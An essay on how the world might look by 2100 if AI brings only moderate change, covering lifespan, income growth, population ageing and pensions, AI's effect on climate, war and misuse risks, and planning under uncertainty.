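AI could bring these changes sooner. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, a "compressed 21st century". He reasons that most progress comes from a few powerful tools, such as gene editing and cheap DNA sequencing, and that small groups often discovered these tools years later than they could have, so millions of expert AI researchers could make such discoveries perhaps ten times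 as fast. Amodei suggests that lifespans could double to about 150, which he calls roughly on trend because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century.

That comparison is the weakest part of the argument, because nobody can repeat the gain from preventing child deaths. Amodei's better reasons include drugs that lengthen rats' lives and animals that live 200 years. These show that biology may allow much slower ageing, but not how soon people could achieve it.

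The objection about slow clinical trials applies here too, since cells grow, animals age and patients respond at their own pace. For example, Insilico Medicine says AI helped it get from a biological target to a candidate drug, rentosertib, in about 18 months, but mid-stage trial results took nearly four more years. Amodei accepts that trials will slow progress, but answers that many are long because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to see any effect. Covid vaccines worked so well that regulators authorised them within a year.

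The vaccine trials were also fast because thousands of people were catching Covid every day. A drug's effect on lifespan can take decades to measure, so the clocks matter a great deal. If researchers proved that a younger clock reading leads to a longer life, they could test each ageing drug in a year or two. That proof would need at least one long trial, but AI could then search through treatments quickly. This makes a compressed century more plausible for the 2050s than for the 2030s. Even so, nobody could demonstrate a 150-year life soon, because only people who are now 76 or older could reach that age by 2100.

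The LEAP experts are far more cautious than Amodei, even when they assume rapid AI progress by 2030. In addition to the life expectancy of 95, they expect tuberculosis, HIV and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050, down from 2.5 million in 2023, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Many of them attributed the remaining deaths to poverty and weak health systems, which new drugs don't fix. They may be too cautious about what AI will discover, as they were about mathematics, but their point about poverty and health systems doesn't depend on how much it discovers.

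### Change without new biology

People can also change a great deal while their biology stays the same. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, probably because of schooling, nutrition and practice with abstract problems. Over fifty years that is 15 points, more than twice what embryo selection might add by 2100. Drugs can work even faster, and some weaken a drive as basic as hunger. American regulators approved one of these, semaglutide, for weight loss in 2021, and three years later about one American adult in eight had taken a drug of that kind.

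AI companions might become a larger part of private life. The LEAP panel expects 15% of adults to use them by 2030 and 30% by 2040, according to AIgazine. A child who grows up confiding in a machine that never gets tired or offended may form different expectations of other people. Nobody has followed such children into adulthood, so any claim about whether companions will change human nature is a guess.

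None of these changes counts as a break so far. Schooling or conversation could meet Bostrom's conditions in principle, but the twentieth century's 15-point rise in IQ wasn't enough to end the moderate scenario. Suffering doesn't look close to becoming rare either. On a scale from 0 to 10, people worldwide rated their lives at 5.44 in 2025, and no group of LEAP forecasters gave a median above 6.1 in any scenario, even with rapid AI.

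Ordinary technology could meet Bostrom's condition about controlling what the senses take in more easily than his other conditions. It would require only headsets good enough that people chose to spend most of their waking hours in them, without surgery or gene editing. Televisions reached nearly every American home in about ten years, so this change could come within a decade of a good enough headset.

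## What the moderate scenario implies

If no such break comes and the moderate scenario holds until 2100, many outcomes are still possible. The average person could be three times as rich as today or nine times, and the world could be at peace or recovering from a nuclear war.

### Income at three rates of growth

World output per person is now about $25,000 a year, after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries. The table shows the level it would reach at three steady growth rates from 2026, and which country is roughly at that level today.

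| Growth per person | 2050 | Similar country today | 2100 | Similar country today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% a year | $36,000 | Chile | $75,000 | Germany |
| 2% a year | $40,000 | Bulgaria | $108,000 | Norway |
| 3% a year | $51,000 | Portugal | $223,000 | none |

The choice of growth rate makes little difference by 2050, when the world's average income would be close to that of Chile or Portugal today. In both countries, nearly every home has electricity and piped water. Life expectancy is above 80, higher than in the United States, and fewer than one child in a hundred dies before the age of five, compared with about one in 27 worldwide. Living like this would be a large improvement for the world's average person, though an American visitor would find most of it familiar.

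At 1.5% growth, the average person in 2100 would be about as rich as the average German is now. At 3%, average income would be almost one and a half times Singapore's today, a level no society has ever had. Today's richest countries are a poor guide to such a world, because Singapore and Qatar hire large numbers of cleaners, builders and nurses from poorer countries. If the whole world had that income, there would be no poorer countries to hire from, so machines would have to do this work or people would have to pay a great deal for it.

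These are averages, and hundreds of millions of people could still be in deep poverty if the world average equaled Chile's. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* describes post-growth economists, who argue that extra income adds little to people's wellbeing once their needs are met. If they are right, whether the poorest countries take part in growth matters more than whether it is 2% or 3%. Some of the gains may not appear as income. Conversable Economist suggests that better health and clean energy from AI research could matter more to people than its effect on growth.

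### Fewer children and more pensioners

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that world population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the probability of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Some countries will shrink much sooner. China's population is projected to fall from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024).

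World population may peak earlier and lower than the UN projects. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick fitted a model to birth rates in 236 countries since 1950, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). The trend is downward in 219 of those countries and levelling off in none. Aris reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) that their model puts the peak in 2056, three decades before the UN's date. A Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), puts that peak at 9.0 billion people.

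Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick argue that nothing in an economy pushes births back up to the replacement rate. They are probably right, but von Foerster's curve is a reminder that birth rates can change within a generation in ways that no model of past births would predict.

Ageing is much more certain than the size of the peak, because everyone who will be over 65 in 2075 is already alive. The number of people over 65 should rise from 852 million in 2025 to 2 billion by 2060, according to US Census Bureau figures in Vesti.az's *Человечество пересекло исторический демографический рубеж* (2026). That would be about a fifth of humanity, slightly less than the share in the European Union today. The United Nations expects people over 65 to outnumber children under 18 by the late 2070s.

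The effect on public finances is easy to calculate if this year's workers pay for this year's pensions. The share of wages that workers must contribute is then

contribution rate = (pension ÷ average wage) × (pensioners ÷ workers)

In a country where a pension is 40% of the average wage and everyone works from 20 to 65 and dies at 85, workers must contribute 18% of their wages if every generation is the same size. If women have 1.4 children on average, each generation is a third smaller than the last, and the contribution rises to 27%. Working until 70 would bring it back to 18%.

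Economic growth doesn't solve this if pensions rise with wages, because pensions then grow as fast as the wages that fund them. If pensions rise only with prices, growth helps a lot. With wages growing 2% a year, a pension worth 40% of the average wage today would be worth 25% of it in 2050, and workers in the shrinking country would then contribute only 17% of their wages. Pensioners would be no poorer than they are now, but they would have fallen well behind everyone else.

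Ageing should also make automation less disruptive. The UN projects that China's population will shrink by about 1% a year, which would leave employers short of workers for many of the jobs that machines can do. But old people need nurses and carers, and Jones and Tonetti expect these to be among the jobs people keep longest. A country could easily have too many accountants and too few carers. The UN recommends lifelong retraining, and longer careers for those who want them, which would help with both problems.

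Poor countries have less time to prepare for aging populations than rich countries had. Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy* reports that two-thirds of humanity live in countries with below-replacement fertility, and warns of countries getting old before they get rich. India and Bangladesh are already below replacement, and their incomes are far lower than Japan's were when its fertility fell that far. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick name slow growth as the main economic consequence of falling births. If they are right, the 1.5% row of the income table is more likely than the 3% row, unless AI does much of the research that the people never born would have done.

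### What a richer world does to the climate

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds an AI industry to DICE, a standard model of how the economy and the climate affect each other. If AI resembles earlier information technology, output per person in the model grows by about 2.1% a year in the second half of the century, instead of slowing to 1.8% by 2100. If AI resembles an industrial revolution, growth reaches 4.1% a year by 2100. Both rates are far below explosive growth, so the moderate scenario could include either.

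All rows below except the last assume that climate policy stays weak, with a world average carbon price of $6 a tonne in 2020 that rises by 2.5% a year. The last row shows the tax that would make people best off.

| | No extra AI | AI like earlier IT | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes of CO₂) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Warming by 2100 | about 3.4°C | about 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
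| Damage done by one more tonne, 2050 | $166 | $126 | $425 |
| Damage done by one more tonne, 2100 | $492 | $376 | $4,107 |
| Best carbon tax in 2100 | $356 | $291 | $557 |

In the IT-like case, emissions in 2100 are almost a quarter higher than with no AI, but warming is only 0.1°C greater, because temperature depends on all the carbon emitted so far and most of the extra carbon comes late in the century. An extra tonne also does less damage, because Ye and colleagues assume that AI helps people adapt, for example through better flood forecasts. In the industrial-revolution case, the added warming outweighs that benefit.

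Data centres account for only part of the higher emissions. In the IT-like case, computing adds 9.9 billion tonnes a year by 2100, and the larger economy adds 12.8 billion. Uses of AI that save energy offset about 8 billion. To cancel the increase completely, these uses would have to cut the carbon emitted per dollar of output by 28%, or by 90% in the industrial-revolution case. *The economic alignment problem* gives a reason to doubt that efficiency alone can do this. A company that makes its factory more efficient usually uses some of the savings to produce more.

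With weak policy, climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's benefits in the IT-like case and a quarter in the other. With the best carbon tax, they cancel only 4% and 1%, respectively. These shares depend heavily on how much harm a given temperature does. Under two other published damage estimates, the weak-policy share in the IT-like case is 5% or 106%, and at 106% the world would have been better off without the AI.

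The model's baseline is also pessimistic. Before adding any AI, it projects 3.4°C of warming in 2100, while most projections of current policies fall between about 2.5°C and 3°C. The differences between the columns are therefore more useful than the temperatures themselves.

Somewhat surprisingly, stricter climate policy raises the share of output worth investing in AI from 5.1% to 12.7% by 2100 in the industrial-revolution case, because warming would damage the economy that AI is supposed to enrich.

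### Ordinary people with dangerous tools

None of these projections includes a major war. The years from 1900 to 1950 had two, and people started them and built the atomic bomb without superhuman intelligence. Another major war could happen even if technology changes only moderately. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population. The same share of the population in 2050 would be nearly 300 million people, and a nuclear war could kill far more.

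Vinge took this danger seriously in his 2007 talk on a world without a singularity. His main explanation for how such a world might come about, that software would fail, looks much less plausible now. But the three futures he described depend on how people use destructive technology, so they apply to a world with good software too.

He called the first "A Return to MADness", after mutually assured destruction, the policy of deterring nuclear attack by threatening to destroy the attacker. In it, environmental stress drives countries back into confrontation, and one "bad afternoon" they use their nuclear weapons. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of the talk, survivors fall back to the Stone Age and gradually die out. Vinge was sceptical of the best-known claims about nuclear winter, but he worried that military planners keep raising the level of damage they consider acceptable.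 He could think of no other threat where so many talented people work directly on our destruction.

In the second future, the "Golden Age", the population falls peacefully to around 3 billion, education spreads, and everyone eventually has a high standard of living. The fall in population no longer looks far-fetched. If the population peaked at 9 billion in 2056 and then shrank by 1% a year, it would reach 3 billion around 2165. Vinge thought this decline would be benign, but he didn't discuss who would fund pensions.

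The third scenario is the "Wheel of Time", in which disasters and recoveries follow one another. Its lasting heroes are archaeologists and people who search old software for lost tools. Vinge considered this the most likely of the three and much more plausible than the Golden Age, although he thought a singularity was the most likely future that avoided catastrophe.

Vinge gave no probabilities, and his charts covered 50,000 years in each direction, a span over which another collapse is plausible. His ranking is much less informative about 2100, by which time even one cycle might not be complete. Bostrom's objection that endless cycles need a strangely well-tuned cause also applies, and Vinge partly conceded it when he noted that the worst disasters could kill everyone.

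His main remedy was to build settlements beyond Earth that could survive without it. These would preserve the species and also help it learn which risks are deadly. We can't tell that from the one civilisation we can observe, but hundreds of settlements could compare their histories, as doctors compare patients. The obstacle was the cost of reaching orbit, then $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram. He wanted governments to cut it at least tenfold by promising to buy launches at a set price.

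Launch prices have since fallen a good part of the way, with SpaceX advertising roughly $1,500 to $3,000 a kilogram on a full rocket. But a settlement that could outlive Earth would have to make its own medicines, computer chips and spare parts, which seems unlikely before 2100. Cheap launch also carries a risk, which Vinge admitted, that the same rockets could deliver bombs anywhere. Fewer nuclear weapons and better defences against pandemics would probably do more for survival this century.

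Vinge's other remedy was research on extending human lifespan, because people who expected to be alive in 500 years would take better care of the future. If the research succeeded, it would also rule out the moderate scenario, which assumes ordinary ageing.

### Harm can arrive before the gains

Jones argues that the weak links slowing AI's benefits may cause its dangers to arrive sooner. AI has to improve nearly every essential task to make an economy much richer, but someone needs to break only one to do great harm. He gives the example of an attacker who uses an AI that is superhuman at software to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

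Suppose output depends on ten equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If AI makes one of them ten times as productive, output rises by 10%. If an attacker cuts one of them to a tenth, output falls by 47%. So AI could be able to cause a disaster while growth was still 2%, and people could not detect that danger from growth statistics.

This calculation probably exaggerates the lasting damage, because people repair what breaks. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. But a pandemic can't be reversed with a backup, and designing a virus is mostly the kind of cognitive work that AI gets better at first.

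In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) compares this with nuclear weapons. During the Cold War the world had to watch essentially two groups, and "we barely got away with that". A model that could design a lethal virus for $20 a month would give the same power to billions. If each of 8 billion people had a one in 100 billion chance of using it in a given year, there would be about an 8% chance that somebody did. Most people couldn't make the virus even with perfect instructions, so controls on laboratory equipment and DNA suppliers would be useful.

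Jones also estimates how much it would be worth paying to reduce such risks. American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they decide how safe a road should be. By that standard, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person. Jones concludes that the United States could easily justify spending $100 billion a year on AI safety, about 0.3% of its output, even if it cared only about people alive today. He guessed that spending in 2025 was around $1 billion.

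Jones admits that the estimate doesn't show whether the spending would reduce the risk. But the programme would pay for itself even if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by only 0.06 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.94%. It would cost $2 trillion over twenty years, and the lives of 340 million Americans, at $10 million each, are worth $3,400 trillion.

Jones has also asked how large a chance of human extinction people should accept in exchange for growth of 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which is the θ in the formula for interest rates. In his model, people should accept a one in three chance of extinction if θ is 1, but only 2% if θ is 2 and 0.5% if θ is 3. The moderate scenario already makes people several times richer by 2100, so at the higher values of θ, doubling their income again would not justify much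 risk of extinction. If AI also halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises to one in four even with θ at 3, because people would be risking their lives in exchange for longer ones. Jones calls this a toy model, and it would be a poor way to settle the question, but it does suggest that medicine is a much better argument than income for developing AI quickly.

### Planning when either future could happen

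Vinge opened his talk by saying that a singularity makes long-term thinking impractical, almost by definition, because nobody can foresee what comes after it. If there is no singularity, he said, planning beyond the next fifty years "could have great practical importance". Governments have to make decisions without knowing whether a singularity will happen. McKendrick (2026) reports that economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, have said in a statement that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and that society must prepare.

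A hypothetical flood barrier costs $10 billion now and prevents $700 million of damage a year from 2036 to 2100. The government discounts future benefits by 3% a year. In this example, the barrier is worthless after a singularity, either because nobody is left to protect or because machines could build a better one for almost nothing.

| Chance of a singularity each year | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 | Value of the barrier today |
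|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0% | $15.3 billion |
| 1% | 21% | 52% | $11.2 billion |
| 2% | 38% | 78% | $8.4 billion |
| 5% | 71% | 98% | $4.0 billion |

The government should build the barrier if the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%, but not if it is 2%. The LEAP panel's forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which matches the 2% row if AGI always leads straight to a singularity. If it does so only half the time, the 1% row is closer and the barrier is worth building. In April 2026, the Metaculus forecast put the first general AI system in 2032. Treating that as the date of a singularity implies a yearly chance of about 11%, which would rule out almost every project of this kind.

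Vinge's claim is therefore right in direction but too strong. A 2% yearly chance of a singularity works like adding about two percentage points to the interest rate. That rules out projects that are barely worthwhile in the moderate scenario, but not the good ones. It also matters much less for investments that pay back early. A $10 billion solar farm that earned $800 million a year for 25 years, starting in 2027, would be worth $13.9 billion with no chance of a singularity and still $11.2 billion with a 2% yearly chance. Its electricity might be even more valuable in a world full of data centres.

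The government could also buy the land for the barrier in 2026, which is cheap, and wait until the early 2030s to decide whether to build. By then it will know much more about AI.

Vinge's claim fails for plans that affect how a singularity would go. Rules on who may use dangerous models, or research on keeping AI under human control, would be most valuable if a singularity is coming. They also help in a moderate world, where people can misuse less capable AI. The same is true of pandemic defences, protection for computer networks and agreements that reduce the risk of nuclear war. I would put all of these ahead of any policy that helps in only one future.

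Moderate carbon taxes come close to that standard, because they do well in Ye and colleagues' model whether AI has a small or large effect on growth. Letting people work longer also comes close, because it fixes much of the pension problem if growth is ordinary, and a government can reverse it quickly if machines start doing most of the work.

Other policies are bets on the moderate scenario. One is paying families to have more children, since a child born in 2030 is unlikely to start work much before 2050. Another is building up a large pension fund for people who will retire in the 2080s. These can still be good bets, but they should have to clear the same higher hurdle as the flood barrier.

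A government that borrows heavily because it expects AI to make the debt trivial is betting on explosive growth. Suppose it owes 100% of a year's output at a fixed interest rate of 3%, repays none of the debt, and borrows only to cover the interest. After ten years, the debt would be about 10% of output if the economy grew by 30% a year, but 110% if it grew by 2%. If the government had also cut taxes and borrowed more in the meantime, the country would be in real trouble at 2% growth, while at 30% it would be so rich that the earlier tax cut hardly mattered.

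The same is true of training fewer people for jobs that AI may take. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that ten years later there are more radiologists and they earn more, because reading scans is only one part of the job. Training a radiologist takes more than a decade, so a country that had followed the advice would now have a shortage it couldn't fix until the late 2030s. Hinton may still turn out to be right about the 2040s, but the shortage would have harmed patients before then.

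### Is this century less important if nothing breaks?

Some people who expect a singularity think this century will decide the whole future, because it will settle whether people or machines are in charge and what goals the machines have. In the moderate scenario, people have not handed control to machines by 2100. They can still change their minds about doing so, and their grandchildren will be richer and better informed when they face the same choice.

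The century would still have permanent effects. Much of the carbon that people emit will stay in the air for centuries, and some of it for many thousands of years. World population would probably begin its first long decline caused by people choosing to have fewer children. A bad enough war or pandemic would do irreversible damage with or without a singularity.

But the moderate scenario would only postpone the decision about superhuman minds, unless people agreed to stop improving AI and kept to that agreement. By 2100, AI would have had 74 more years of improvement, and the world would be closer to the limits on physical growth that Karnofsky describes. Even Vinge's Golden Age would eventually end, since he thought it reasonable that the species would become "something greater" within some tens of thousands of years without a singularity.

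A delay could be very useful or quite harmful. In a 2023 survey, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and more time might lower that risk. But a delay also leaves more years in which a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen first. If the chance of such a catastrophe is one in a thousand each year, the chance of at least one by 2100 is about 7%.

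Suppose that a singularity in the next few years had a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. Waiting until 2100 would improve the odds of survival only if it cut that chance to below 14%, to make up for the 7% risk along the way. Jones wants to use that time to prepare, with more money for safety and perhaps a large tax on AI chips to pay for it. If people didn't prepare and the danger stayed at 20%, the delay would lower their chance of survival from 80% to 74%.
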